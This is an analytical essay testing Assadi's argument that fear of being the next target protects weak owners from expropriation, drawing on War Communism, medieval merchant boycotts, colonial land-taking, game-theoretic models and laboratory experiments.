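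In this test, the range of divisions that survive is always as wide as the amount the fight would destroy. Focal points matter inside that range because many divisions there are better than fighting, and the existing one is easy to settle on. Outside it, someone can gain by fighting, however obvious the existing division is. An owner certain to lose, as Alaska would be, could keep at most what the fight would destroy, which is 20 in this example.

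Buchanan thought some kinds of wealth were further than others from what their owners could expect in a new settlement. People who live by their skills would often still do fairly well, though he admits that a concertmaster's talent might be worthless without law. Inherited land or shares may bear no relation to what the owner could defend or bargain for, so by this reasoning rentiers are especially exposed to losses if the division is reopened. Buchanan expected them to be the most willing to give up some of their wealth in return for security.

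A government can protect almost any division if it is determined enough. But Buchanan expected enforcement to become harder, especially in a democracy, as more people came to think they would do better under a new settlement. He supported this with reasoning and invented numbers, and gave no evidence of how much real societies lose when they reopen a settled division.

### War Communism in Russia

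Assadi takes his evidence from Russia. Between 1918 and 1921, under a policy called War Communism, the Bolsheviks nationalised industry without compensation, took food from the peasants, tried to eliminate private trade and hoped to abolish money. Trotsky later recalled Lenin predicting that Russia would be the greatest state in the world within six months.

In his interview with AXRP, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80%, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40%. He added that Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60% of their population. Markevich and Harrison (2011), in *Great War, Civil War, and Recovery*, estimated Russia's national income for each year of the period, which makes it possible to check some of these figures. Converted to percentages of the 1913 level, their estimates for the territory that became the Soviet Union are:

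| Year | National income | Large-scale industry | Agriculture |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1913 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1917 | 82 | 73 | 80 |
| 1918 | 50 | 31 | 61 |
| 1919 | 43 | 17 | 53 |
| 1920 | 42 | 17 | 50 |
| 1921 | 38 | 16 | 45 |
| 1922 | 44 | 22 | 54 |
| 1927/28 | 110 | 118 | 111 |

Assadi's figure for industry is well supported. Large-scale industry shrank by 84% between 1913 and 1921, or by 78% measured from 1917, when the Bolsheviks took power. Small workshops did better, so industry overall fell by about three-quarters from its 1913 level.

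His figure for the harvest is also plausible. Farm output, which includes more than grain, fell by 44% from 1917 to 1921 and by 55% from 1913 to 1921. For wages, Markevich and Harrison cite a much worse figure than his. By the end of the civil war, money wages bought only about 4% of what they had bought before the world war. Workers survived partly by bartering and using up stocks, so their consumption fell less than their wages.

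People had good reason to leave the cities, though national income figures can't confirm how many did. In the spring of 1919 the average worker in Petrograd ate fewer than 1,600 calories a day, less than half as much as four years later.

War Communism did not cause all of this. Russia had been fighting Germany and Austria since 1914, and its national income had already fallen 18% by 1917. That was a fairly ordinary loss, since the continental powers that Markevich and Harrison compare lost 23% on average.

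The effects of the civil war are harder to separate from those of the confiscations, because both began at about the same time. Markevich and Harrison think the confiscations did more damage than the fighting. Half of the fall in large-scale industrial output came in 1918, before the heaviest fighting of 1919, and the decline was concentrated in the sectors that the state nationalised. When the fighting died down, output at first stayed at around 40% of its prewar level.

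This conclusion relies heavily on 1918, which Markevich and Harrison describe as the most poorly documented year. Russia's old army also dissolved that year, which alone accounts for more than a fifth of the fall in national income. Factories that had supplied the army presumably lost orders. Civil wars can also ruin an economy without a policy like War Communism. During the American Civil War, Confederate production fell by half and real wages fell to 11% of their prewar level. Confiscation probably did a great deal of harm in Russia, but we can't tell how much from these figures.

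The evidence from farming shows more clearly how the harm came about. The state took whatever food the peasants had beyond their own needs, so they had no reason to grow a surplus. They hid food, and officials searched for it. A famine followed in 1921, after a run of terrible harvests. War and bad weather also contributed to those harvests, and Markevich and Harrison say that nobody has yet worked out how much each cause mattered.

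In March 1921 the Bolsheviks announced the New Economic Policy, which brought back private trade and small businesses. Output began to recover the next year. This fits Assadi's argument, although the end of the fighting also helped, and much of the early growth came from restarting idle factories. But the recovery did not require giving everything back, since the state kept large-scale industry, which by 1927/28 was producing more than it had in 1913.

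Income per person was then still about 3% below its 1913 level and roughly a quarter below its prewar trend. That gap includes the lasting damage from both wars.

War Communism was a general seizure. The state took property from factory owners, traders and peasants, and it took grain from the peasants repeatedly. Their response shows that people produce less when someone keeps taking what they produce, but not how they respond when someone takes a stranger's property and leaves theirs alone. To support the Alaska argument, we would need to see farmers in Ohio planting less because Alaskans had lost their land. Russia had no large group of untouched owners in which to look for such an effect. The case is therefore good evidence that D can be enormous in a general seizure, but weak evidence about q in a confined one or about the effects of a one-time levy.

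The economic collapse also did not stop the Bolsheviks for about three years. They stayed in power while workers and peasants went hungry. Fearon mentions a similar explanation for some wars, in which leaders enjoy the benefits while soldiers and citizens suffer the harm. The harm from reopening a property division restrains people only if it falls on those who make the decision, or on someone who can stop them.

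But a narrow seizure could be a mistake even if it did far less damage than War Communism. In the Alaska example, a permanent loss of about half a percent of the other states' wealth would cancel their gain. So would an added risk of that size. Owners outside Alaska would only have to become slightly less willing to invest, but that would happen only if they saw the seizure as a threat to themselves.

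## Why would those who are not the target defend it?

A farmer in Ohio has a selfish reason to defend Alaskans only if he thinks their loss would make his own farm less safe. Assadi's argument depends on a great many people thinking this way. Game theorists have worked out when a bystander would be right to worry, and experimenters have paid people to act as bystanders.

### A vote on other people's wealth

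*Political Economy of Redistribution* (Diermeier, Egorov and Sonin, 2017) studies a society that can vote repeatedly on who owns what. Its simplest example has five players and ten indivisible units of wealth. Players 1 to 4 start with 1, 2, 3 and 4 units, and player 5 starts with none. Only player 5 can propose changes. A proposal needs three votes to pass, and one of them must be his, so he can veto any change. Players who would neither gain nor lose from a proposal vote for it, since player 5 could win them over with a tiny bribe.

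Player 5 would like to take everything, and he could try to do it in two steps:

| | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 | Player 4 | Player 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| After a first vote | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| After a second vote | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

The first proposal takes nothing from players 1 and 2. If there were no later vote, they would have no reason to oppose it, and it would pass. But once players 3 and 4 own nothing, they lose nothing by voting with player 5 again, and those three votes are enough to take the last 3 units from players 1 and 2. Players 1 and 2 expect this, so they vote against the first proposal even though they don't care about players 3 and 4.

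A bigger bribe wouldn't change their minds. Diermeier and colleagues assume that players are patient, which in this example means that a unit in the next round is worth more than 11/12 of a unit now. One unit in every round is then worth more than 12 units once, so Player 1 would turn down all ten units if he could keep them for only one round.

But this doesn't save the original division. Player 5 can instead propose (2, 2, 2, 0; 4), where the last number is his own holding. Player 1 gains a unit and player 2 loses nothing, so both vote yes. Player 3 loses a unit and player 4 loses everything. The process then stops, because if player 5 tried to take player 3's 2 units as well, players 1 and 2 would again face two players with nothing to lose, so they would vote with player 3 to block him. The players might also end up at (3, 3, 3, 0; 1) or (2, 2, 0, 2; 4). Player 4, who was the richest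 at the start, loses in every case.

In this example, a division lasts only if three of the first four players hold equal amounts and the remaining one has nothing. Diermeier and colleagues thus support one step in Assadi's argument, that people can defend a stranger's property because they fear for their own. Their example gives less support to his conclusion, because the bystanders defend equal holdings and help to overturn the existing allocation on the way to them.

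### Who defends whom

The size of a protective group depends on the voting rule. If a change needs k votes out of n, then n − k + 1 refusals block it. Diermeier and colleagues prove that the players without a veto end up in groups of exactly this size, with equal wealth inside each group, and that anyone left over has nothing. With five players, a group needs three members if a change requires three votes, but only two if it requires four. In the four-vote case, the division (1, 3, 3, 1; 2) can therefore last, with one richer pair and one poorer pair.

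Thirteen states can block an amendment to the American constitution. If one state also had a veto of its own, the other forty-nine would, in the model, form three groups of thirteen equally wealthy states, and ten states would own nothing. The real distribution looks nothing like this, so something the model leaves out must be protecting the states' property. In the model, nobody fights over property or works less for fear of losing what he makes, so c and D in the seizure condition are zero and only the spillover risk, q, deters seizure. The example shows that q alone might protect very little of the existing allocation.

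The members of a group defend each other because one member's loss leads to further losses. In general, if a player in a stable division loses some of his wealth, exactly n − k other players without a veto later lose some of theirs. As long as the first victim has not become poorer than the next group down, these later victims all started at least as rich as he did.

Suppose the five players share twelve units as (4, 4, 2, 2; 0), and a change needs four votes. Player 5 takes one of player 3's units, leaving (4, 4, 1, 2; 1). Player 4 might be the next to lose a unit, or the players might move to (4, 1, 1, 4; 2), which everyone except player 2 would accept. Player 2 would then fall from 4 units to 1 because player 3, who had half as much, had lost one. Player 2 has a good reason to defend player 3 at the outset if he expects this, but none if he expects player 4 to be the next victim. Both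 expectations are consistent with rational play.

A poor owner can have rich defenders, which helps Assadi. But the poor have no corresponding reason to defend the rich, and people who own nothing vote for every seizure.

The protection also depends on wealth coming in units that are not too small. If player 5 could take very small amounts while the others were no more patient than before, he could gradually undercut the groups until he owned everything. One player also ends up with everything in several earlier models of repeated voting, beginning with one the political scientist Anastassios Kalandrakis published in 2004. Diermeier and colleagues think their result, with separate classes of owners, is more realistic.

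### How protecting one owner can expose the others

The division (3, 3, 3, 0; 1) is stable when three votes are required and only player 5 has a veto, but not if player 1 gets a veto too. Nobody can then take anything from player 1 without his consent, so he no longer needs players 2 and 3 for protection. He and player 5 need one more vote to change the division, and player 4, who owns nothing, will supply it. They can move to (4, 1, 1, 1; 3), where players 1 and 4 each gain one unit, player 5 gains two, and players 2 and 3 each drop from 3 units to 1. The two players with vetoes could also take all ten units for themselves.

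Requiring more votes can do the same kind of damage, even though it looks like a safeguard for owners. If a change to (3, 3, 3, 0; 1) needs four votes instead of three, two refusals are enough to block it. Players 1 and 2 can then protect each other without player 3, so they will vote for (4, 4, 0, 0; 2), which leaves player 3 with nothing.

Diermeier and colleagues show that these cases are typical. Giving a veto to someone who owns anything upsets a stable division, unless a change already needs everyone's consent. Raising the voting requirement usually upsets one too. But if, for example, six players without a veto have one unit each, the division survives when the size of a protective group falls from three to two, because six people divide evenly into groups of either size.

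A weak owner is better off when powerful owners rely on the same general rule as he does and have no private guarantee of their own, because fear for their own property can then give them a reason to defend his. A veto would help Alaska if Alaska held it, but if Texas and California held vetoes instead, they would have less reason to worry about what happened to Alaska.

### Removing a rival

In *Coalition Formation in Non-Democracies* (2008), Daron Acemoglu, Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin ask which members of a ruling group can survive when they cannot make binding promises to each other. Each member has some amount of power, and any set with more than half of the group's total can permanently remove the rest without loss to itself. The survivors can then do the same to each other.

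Suppose three members have powers of 3, 4 and 5. Any two of them can remove the third:

- If 4 and 5 removed 3, then 5 would be the stronger of the two and would remove 4.
- If 3 and 5 removed 4, then 5 would remove 3.
- If 3 and 4 removed 5, then 4 would remove 3.

If any two members combined to eliminate the third, the weaker of the two would be eliminated next. He therefore refuses to join, and all three survive. The member with a power of 3 is safe even though he could not defend himself against the other two, and his safety does not depend on anyone liking him.

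If a fourth member with a power of 0.5 joins, the other three can remove him. None of them has a reason to object, because they know that the members with powers of 3, 4 and 5 will hold each other in check afterwards. The newcomer can't save himself by offering to replace one of them, either. If he joined the two weaker members against the strongest, for example, the member with a power of 4 would have more than half of the remaining 7.5 and could remove both of his allies. The same is true for a fourth member with any power below 1.

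The newcomer does much better with a power of 2. He, 3 and 4 have a combined power of 9, and none of them has more than half of it, so they would be stable as a trio. They can therefore remove 5, the strongest member, and they do. Members 3 and 4 prefer this to removing the newcomer because in the model a member's share of the spoils rises with his share of the group's power. Member 4 would have four-ninths of the power in a group with 2 and 3, but only a third in a group with 3 and 5.

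A weak party is therefore safe only if its removal would unsettle those who remain. Whether the remaining group is stable also depends on its size. When members have nearly equal power, the groups that last have 1, 3, 7, 15 or 31 members, where each number is one more than twice the previous one. Among fifty states of roughly equal strength, thirty-one could remove the other nineteen and then stay together. The nineteen states' similarity to their attackers would not protect them.

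Unlike real bystanders, the members in this model know exactly how strong everyone is and where the removals will stop. A person who isn't sure whether the survivors would turn on each other might protect even a tiny member to be safe. Assadi's argument depends heavily on such uncertainty. It requires Ohioans to doubt that a seizure would stop at Alaska, and the 0.5 case shows what happens if they don't.

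### When wealth is power

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin were writing about power, and the members in their model do not become stronger by removing someone, whereas thieves often gain strength from a robbery. In *Pillage and property*, Jordan (2006) analysed games in which any coalition can rob a weaker one, without cost and with certainty. In one of these games, a coalition's power is its total wealth, so each successful robbery makes the next one easier. People who would neither gain nor lose from a robbery stay out of it.

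Suppose A has 50, B has 25 and C has 25, and A wants to rob B. If C stood aside, A would win and have 75, and could then rob C. C therefore sides with B. Together they have 50, the same as A, and since only a stronger coalition can rob a weaker one, A can't take anything. A could offer B a share for helping to rob C, but A would demand some of the loot. That would leave A richer than B, who would be the next victim, so B refuses.

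Now suppose that A has 50, B has 30 and C has 20. B can rob C and end up with 50. A has no reason to stop this, because A and B will then be equally strong and neither can rob the other. C's fifth of the total wealth does not protect C, because the robbery would not endanger a bystander as it would have in the first example.

Very few divisions are stable in this game. Jordan proved that the number is always finite, although wealth can take any value. With three players and 100 units, the only stable ones are 100–0–0, 50–50–0 and 50–25–25, in any order. If A had 50, B had 26 and C had 24, B could rob C. Jordan's *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* (2009) calls the balance of power "typically too delicate" to support every efficient division of wealth. He showed that a looser definition of stability can support them all in a large class of these games.

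Real owners are unlikely to hold exactly a half and two quarters, because even a modest cost of fighting would make many more divisions last, as in Fearon's example of two sides dividing $100. Jordan's game is more useful for showing whose side a bystander would take when nothing else restrains him. There is little evidence on whether people behave this way. *Asymmetric majority pillage games* (Kerber, Rowat and Yoshihara, 2023) changes the model to make empirical tests possible, by letting some people add more power to a coalition than others do. It shows that with three players there is sometimes no stable set of divisions.

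### Paying bystanders to stand aside

So far every bystander has known what the others would do. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats the defence of rights as a coordination problem among citizens. A ruler can take property from one group if another tolerates it, but he fails if both challenge him. Citizens deter him only if they can be expected to react together to any violation, even one that harms only one group. This is hard to arrange because the ruler can buy one group's support with what he takes from the other.

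Cason and Mui (2012), in *Coordinating Resistance through Communication and Repeated Interaction*, give a numerical example of this. A leader faces two people. If he takes from one of them, the victim loses 6 and the leader gains 3, since half of what he takes is wasted. He then passes 1 of his 3 to the other person, the beneficiary. The victim and the beneficiary then decide at the same time whether to challenge him. Each challenger bears a cost whether or not the challenge succeeds, and it succeeds only if both challenge him.

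If they play only once, a selfish beneficiary never challenges the leader, because she would be spending effort to lose her bribe. The victim knows this and doesn't challenge either. Taking from both people at once is riskier for the leader, because both would then gain by challenging him together.

Suppose instead that the beneficiary might be a victim later and would lose 6. Leaving aside the cost of a challenge, her bribe of 1 is a bad deal if accepting it raises her chance of that loss by more than one in six. In the Alaska example, the threshold was about half a percentage point, because the loot was tiny compared with what the other Americans owned. A ruler can get bystanders to accept a much greater risk by offering them a bribe that is large relative to their property.

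Weingast's general remedy is for citizens to agree beforehand on what counts as a violation, for example in a constitution or a pact between rival elites. The agreement works as a focal point, since each group can expect the other to react when the ruler commits one. Merchants who traded abroad had a similar problem, and some organised boycotts of rulers who robbed any one of them.

Weingast applies his theory to England's Glorious Revolution of 1688. In the early 1680s Charles II drove his Whig opponents out of many local offices, and most of the rival Tories supported him. His successor, James II, turned on the Tories as well. Leading men from both parties then invited William of Orange to invade, and in 1689 Parliament drew up a Declaration of Rights that listed the acts it would not accept from a king. The Tories would have been right to fear being next, but they went along with the attack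 on the Whigs for years and joined them only after becoming targets themselves.

### When the defender becomes the next target

In the argument so far, a bystander puts himself at risk by letting a seizure happen. But a ruler can also punish people who try to stop him. Cason and Mui describe a leader who begins by taking from A and paying B. If B accepts this, the leader keeps taking from A. If B challenges him, he takes from B in the next round and pays A. He gives up only if A then challenges him too, so that both have shown they will defend each other.

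B therefore has to guess what sort of person A is. If A is selfish, A will take the bribe when it comes, and B will have made herself the permanent victim for nothing. Even someone who dislikes the leader's conduct and wants him to fail might keep quiet. In the seizure condition, q is the extra risk of joining in, but here the extra risk comes from refusing to join in, so fear for one's own property becomes a reason to abandon the victim.

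Cason and Mui had people play this game for money in a laboratory, some groups for a known number of rounds and others for an uncertain number. Leaders did target beneficiaries who had challenged them. Taking from one person and paying the other was less common than in the one-shot game, but leaders still did it at least half the time. The reduction was about the same whether or not the number of rounds was known. Successful joint resistance was more common in the early rounds.

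In another version, the experimenters shuffled the two people's labels every round, so the leader couldn't tell which of them had defied him before. Beneficiaries were significantly more likely to challenge him, and joint resistance succeeded more often. This is good evidence that fear of retaliation had kept people from resisting. It also suggests that a secret ballot would help a weak owner, because his neighbours could vote against a seizure without becoming the next target.

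### What happens when bystanders can talk

Talk should have no effect in the one-shot game if everyone is selfish. A beneficiary can promise to challenge the leader, but she would still do better by taking the bribe, and the victim knows it. Yet in a 2007 experiment with this game, Cason and Mui found that leaders took from people somewhat less often when the two potential victims could exchange non-binding messages. Mary Rigdon and Adam Smith replicated the result in 2010. Leaders who could read the messages used them to choose whom to target.

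If a game has no later round, a beneficiary who challenges the leader can't be protecting her future. She must dislike what he is doing or feel some obligation to the victim. These results are therefore evidence that bystanders will sometimes defend a victim, but not that they do so for Assadi's reason.

Messages helped in the repeated game too. In Cason and Mui's 2012 paper, the two people could privately signal whether they meant to challenge, and leaders then tried to divide them substantially less often. The beneficiary's signal mattered most, because the beneficiary has something to give up by challenging, while the victim's wish to resist is already obvious. These signals also did more to coordinate the two than their record of past resistance did. Repeating the game without messages was no more effective than allowing messages in a game played once.

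Free conversation helps people resist together more than a simple signal does. In *Rich Communication, Social Motivations, and Coordinated Resistance against Divide-and-Conquer* (2015), Cason and Mui found that joint resistance succeeded 15% of the time when communication was restricted and 58% of the time when people could write whatever they liked. Even with free communication, a leader still had roughly a two in five chance of avoiding successful joint resistance, although only two people had to agree.

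In practice, committees, parties or governments often make such decisions, and they might be more calculating than individuals. In *Individual versus Group Play in the Repeated Coordinated Resistance Game* (2015), Cason and Mui replaced every player with a small group. Leaders tried to divide their subjects, and subjects resisted, as often as when the players were individuals. Communication again helped subjects resist.

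These games all have a leader who stands apart from his victims. The Alaska example is closer to a society of equals who could rob each other. *Trust and Communication in a Property Rights Dilemma* (Ahn, Balafoutas and colleagues, 2016) tested that situation directly. People could put their resources into producing or stealing. They could avoid the waste by following a norm against theft, or by paying a small amount for collective protection of everyone's wealth. When they could send each other free-form messages, most people put far less into theft, and most groups produced much more. Everyone who gave up stealing was also a possible victim, so self-interest explains their restraint more easily than it explains a beneficiary's challenge in a one-shot game.

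But talking also helps people organise a seizure. If the other forty-nine states could negotiate freely, they might defend Alaska or agree on how to divide it. In Cason and Mui's games, only the leader could propose to take anything, so the other two people had nothing to plan except resistance.

In the laboratory, a bystander can easily imagine being the victim, because the two people facing the leader have the same role and payoffs, and he can switch targets whenever he likes. Outside the laboratory, a ruler can choose victims whom the bystanders will never resemble, as when he seizes property only from people of one race, and the bystanders may then welcome the bribe.

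## Does the argument restrain a party far stronger than the rest?

The leader in Cason and Mui's games failed whenever both of his subjects challenged him. A party strong enough to win even against joint resistance doesn't need to fear being the next target, so only the lost trade and investment, D, can deter it. If fighting also costs it little and it keeps all the loot, the seizure condition reduces to V > D.

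D may still be large. Suppose a king could seize an estate worth $100, and he earns $20 a year from other people's trade. At an interest rate of 5%, that income is worth $400, so he would lose by the seizure if it permanently drove away more than a quarter of the trade. If he instead got nearly everything he wanted from his own lands and earned only $2 a year from trade, that income would be worth $40, and he would gain from the seizure even if all trade stopped.

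A party has nothing to fear from a general scramble for property only if it is stronger than everyone else combined. The other forty-nine states could easily defeat Alaska, but Texas could not hold off the rest of the country, so Texans have reason to fear a scramble. In the coalition model of Acemoglu and his colleagues, too, a member could remove all the others only if he had more than half the total power. The forty-nine states would be invulnerable only as long as they acted together and trusted each other to continue.

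### Hume's defenceless creatures

In *Of Justice*, a section of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined a rational species living among humans but so weak in body and mind that it could never resist them or make them feel its resentment. He thought people would have a duty of humanity to treat these creatures gently, but would owe them no justice, and the creatures could own nothing. "Our permission is the only tenure, by which they hold their possessions," he wrote. In his view, rules of property exist because they are useful to the people who keep them. Taking things from the creatures would never cause people any inconvenience, so a rule against it would be useless.

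He then imagined people who could each meet all their own needs and even reproduce alone. They too would have no reason to respect anyone's property. In the seizure condition, c and q are zero for the helpless creatures, and D is zero for the self-sufficient people.

Many philosophers reject Hume's claim about what the strong *owe* the weak, because it seems to leave a helpless person without rights. His claim is harder to dismiss as an account of what the strong will do out of self-interest, which is the subject of Assadi's argument. If Hume is right, a purely selfish party, however rational, will not respect the property of someone who can't hurt it unless seizing that property would hurt the party in some other way.

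Assadi thinks he has found another way. Hume treated humans as a single party facing the creatures, but humans also own property that they want to protect from each other. If one man took a creature's field, his human neighbour might worry about losing his own. Hume's example therefore doesn't refute Assadi, but the creatures' safety would depend entirely on their masters' fear of one another. The masters could easily remove that fear by agreeing that only humans may own things.

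Hume also gave real examples, starting with animals, towards whom he thought people were plainly in this position. He thought Europeans' much greater power tempted them to imagine that they were in the same position towards American Indians, and that they abandoned even humanity in their treatment of them. This suggests that the imagined creatures would fare badly, since humanity was the only protection he had left them. He was more hopeful about women, whom men in many countries had barred from owning property. Men were strong enough to keep this up while they were united, but he thought women could usually "break the confederacy" by winning over individual men. A weak group may therefore have some protection if the strong group consists of many people with separate attachments.

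### Rulers who need merchants

A medieval ruler was much stronger than a foreign merchant in his port. The merchant's countrymen could rarely send an army to help him, because attacking a distant walled city was expensive and risky. But the ruler wanted to tax trade. In *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement*, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast (1994) used a repeated game to explain how merchants could protect themselves by relying on the ruler's interest in that revenue.

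Suppose 1,000 merchants bring $100,000 of trade to a city each year. The city collects 10% in tax and spends 4% on protecting them, so it keeps $6,000. It can save $4 by not protecting one merchant. He can refuse to come back, but the others will take over nearly all of his business. If total trade falls by ten cents, the city loses less than a cent a year. If three friends leave with him and trade falls by $1.60, the city loses about ten cents a year.

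This problem gets worse as trade grows. Losing one merchant hurts a city that has few, but makes almost no difference at the most valuable level of trade. Greif and colleagues show that a boycott cannot keep the city honest at that level if only the victims take part, or only the victims and a limited number of others who hear about each case.

If all 1,000 merchants left, however, the city would lose $6,000 a year. The merchants' guild would not even have to notice every abuse. With only a one in a thousand chance of finding out about a single merchant's case, the city's expected loss would be $6 a year, compared with a one-time saving of $4. In general, the threat of a full boycott works if

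p ≤ (t − p) × δ/(1 − δ)

where t is the tax rate, p is the cost of protection as a share of trade, and δ is what a dollar next year is worth to the city today. In this example, the city behaves well as long as δ is at least 0.4.

But a boycott also makes the few merchants who ignore it very valuable to the city, which then has good reason to treat them well. That gives merchants a reason to come, so a guild needs a way to punish members who break the boycott, such as expelling them from a profitable monopoly at home. *On the Enforcement of Trade Embargoes by the Merchant Guilds* (von der Fehr and Harbord, 2018) offers another solution. In its model, individual merchants have no incentive to break the boycott if guilds demand compensation for the victims.

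The best evidence comes from Bruges, which treated organised and disorganised merchants differently. In 1280 the German merchants and most other foreigners moved their trade to nearby Aardenburg because of abuses in Bruges. They returned after two years, when Bruges promised to respect their rights. According to *Securing Property Rights from the Grabbing Hand of the State*, Greif's longer account of the theory, Bruges then broke its promise to the Germans but kept it with other foreign merchants, including the well-organised Italians and Spaniards. The Germans' local office could not stop merchants in Germany from trading with Bruges during the next boycott.

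The German towns solved this problem in 1284, during an embargo against Norway. When Bremen refused to take part, the other towns shut its merchants out of all the German offices abroad. From 1307 to 1309 the Germans boycotted Bruges on their own, and this time Bruges kept the agreement that followed. When they boycotted it again in 1358, Bruges tried to split them by offering privileges to Cologne, but Cologne refused, and Bruges came to terms in 1360.

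Boycotts could also fail. In 1340 the ruler of Tabriz, in Persia, confiscated the goods of many Genoese merchants. Genoa banned trade with the city, and four years later the ruler promised compensation and better treatment. The merchants went back, but he did not protect them, and attackers robbed them and killed many. Economic historians disagree about what guilds were for. *Social Capital and Collusion*, by Roberta Dessí and Sheilagh Ogilvie, disputes Greif and colleagues' model and stresses that guilds and rulers shared monopoly profits at other people's expense.

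The thousandth merchant in the example is a little like a rentier. The city would lose little if he left, and he is safe only because the other 999 would leave if it robbed him. They have good reason to, because each of them is just as dispensable and could be robbed next. A rentier who doesn't trade at all would need the merchants to stop work on behalf of someone outside their guild.

### Taxing instead of taking

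A strong ruler may also leave people with some of their property because he can get more by taxing them. In the 1990s the economist Mancur Olson explained this by comparing two bandits. A roving bandit takes everything he can find and moves on. A stationary bandit, who controls a territory and expects to stay, takes only part of what people produce so that they will keep producing it.

For example, suppose villagers grow a harvest worth $100 when nobody taxes them, and each percentage point of tax reduces it by $1. A 50% tax yields $25, half of a $50 harvest, while a tax of 40% or 60% yields $24. If the bandit instead surprised the villagers and took the whole $100, they would plant nothing the next year. Ignoring interest, four years of taxes would match that seizure. He therefore gains more by taxing them only if he expects to stay more than four years before a rival drives him out.

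On AXRP, Assadi gave the example of the Mongols who conquered China. They planned to kill the inhabitants and turn the land into pasture, until Yelü Chucai persuaded them to tax the Chinese instead. Yelü Chucai was a Khitan from a family that had once ruled northern China, though Assadi called him a Mongol nobleman. The story comes from Chinese texts, not from *The Secret History of the Mongols*, as Assadi said. These are a memorial inscription for Yelü Chucai and the official history of the Yuan dynasty, which scholars compiled around 1370, some 140 years after the event. Both texts say he promised the ruler Ögedei 500,000 ounces of silver a year, along with silk and grain. Both also praise him, so they may exaggerate how close the Mongols came to carrying out the plan.

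Even if the story is accurate, it shows only that the Mongols wanted a steady income from the Chinese. In 1236 Ögedei granted large numbers of Chinese households to his relatives and commanders. A few years later, over Yelü Chucai's objections, the court gave the right to collect taxes to a merchant who offered to double the revenue.

A landlord who lives on rent has still less protection from this reasoning. The ruler could take over his title and collect the same rent from the same farmers. The farmers would have as much reason to work as before, so the harvest would not shrink. The landlord is safe only if taking his land would discourage other people from investing, which again depends on whether they think the ruler might take their property too.

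### What conquerors left alone

In his essay, Assadi argues that even conquerors seldom took everything. Some Indian royal houses kept their lands throughout British rule, and he told AXRP that the Aztec royal family became Spanish nobles. He said that ennobling them made Mexico easier to run, because people there already accepted their authority. That was a good reason to spare a useful prince, but it would not lead a conqueror to spare a rentier. Many of the Aztec royal family's subjects did worse than the family itself, since Spain gave conquistadors the right to tribute and labour from whole towns.

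Filan thought that conquest had often led to slavery, as it did under the Romans. Assadi replied that the Romans had not enslaved everyone in Gaul or taken most of the land there. Both were right, since neither outcome was unusual. The historian Patrick Wolfe more usefully distinguished colonists who wanted the inhabitants' labour, and so needed them to stay, from settlers who wanted their land and had reason to get rid of them.

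Tasmania belongs to the second group, and Assadi considers it the clearest case in which total expropriation was rational. Rising seas had separated the island from Australia about 12,000 years ago, and its small population had very simple tools when British settlers arrived in 1803. The colonists killed many Tasmanians in the war that followed, and the colonial government moved most of the survivors to Flinders Island, where disease killed a large share of them. The Tasmanians' descendants still live in Tasmania, many through women who lived with seal hunters. Assadi thinks the case differs from modern economies because the gap in technology was enormous and the two peoples had never shared a system of property. He adds that negotiation was impossible because the Tasmanians had no authorities to negotiate with.

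Historians have given reasons to doubt parts of this account. The Tasmanians were less helpless than Hume's creatures, since they killed more than 200 colonists. In 1830 the governor sent a line of over 2,000 men across the settled districts to drive them out, but the men captured only two Tasmanians. Some negotiation was also possible. George Augustus Robinson, the government's go-between, persuaded the remaining bands to surrender. The historian Henry Reynolds argues that they did so under an agreement they expected the government to honour.

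British officials also described the Tasmanians as subjects under the protection of the law, although they did not recognise Tasmanian ownership of land. The colonists bought, sold and mortgaged land among themselves, and apparently did not think that taking the island from its first owners made their own titles less safe. Assadi can say that the Tasmanians were never part of the colonists' property system, although the colonists themselves had excluded them.

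### Raid or trade

The United States dealt for much longer with the peoples whose land it wanted, and it often paid them for the land. In *Raid or Trade?*, Anderson and McChesney (1994) tried to explain when settlers would buy land from Native Americans and when they would fight for it. In their model, as in Fearon's, each side compares a bargain with what it expects from a war.

Suppose a tribe is certain to lose a war over land worth $100 to the settlers. If the war would cost the settlers $40, they will pay up to $40 to avoid it. If an army covers $30 of that cost, they will pay no more than $10. If the tribe holds out for $15, the settlers will call in the army, even though the war costs the country $40, which is $25 more than the tribe was asking.

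The historical pattern roughly fits this. Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, which quotes a summary by the journalist John Tierney, reports that treaties far outnumbered battles in each decade from 1790 to 1840, but battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades. (The International Center for Law & Economics' summary of *Raid or Trade?* dates the end of the peaceful period to about 1830.) Settlers had at first relied on themselves and local militias, but the country acquired a larger standing army in the 1840s and expanded it during the Civil War. Its officers could advance their careers by fighting. An article in The American Conservative adds that the Plains tribes moved with the bison herds, which made it harder to establish who owned the land and could sell it.

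These counts show how the United States acquired land, but not every treaty was a free sale. Wood (1992), in *The elasticity of force*, concluded that the government used its military superiority to push down the prices it paid. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion*, reach a similar result in a model where settlers use violence to get land more cheaply.

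Kades, in *The Dark Side of Efficiency* (2000), argues that raid and trade were two ends of a continuum, and that the colonists mixed methods to keep their costs down. They seldom fought because fighting was expensive, and he thinks they would have been more brutal if brutality had been cheaper. Disease and the loss of wild game weakened the tribes, and settlers contributed to both. In *Johnson v. M'Intosh* (1823), the Supreme Court held that only the federal government could acquire land from Native Americans, so the tribes could not get a better price from a rival buyer. Within two centuries of the first settlements, the settlers held title to almost the whole continent.

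The prices give some idea of how profitable this was. According to the Independent Institute's *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West*, a polemical article that draws on Anderson and McChesney, payments for Native American land totaled some $800 million by the twentieth century. That is about 42 cents an acre across the 1.9 billion acres of the lower forty-eight states. From 1820 the government charged buyers at least $1.25 an acre for public land. The comparison is crude because the dollars come from different decades and tribes received nothing for some of the land. But it suggests that a strong buyer could take much of the value of someone's property without taking all of it by force.

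People treated their equals differently in the California gold rush. The goldfields had almost no government in 1848, and the economist John Umbeck found that miners divided the land by contract. They defended the claim of any miner who followed the rules, but anyone could take it if he broke them. Umbeck argued that nobody would accept a contract that gave him less than he could win by force. Most miners had guns and were about equally dangerous, so he expected them to receive claims of roughly equal value.

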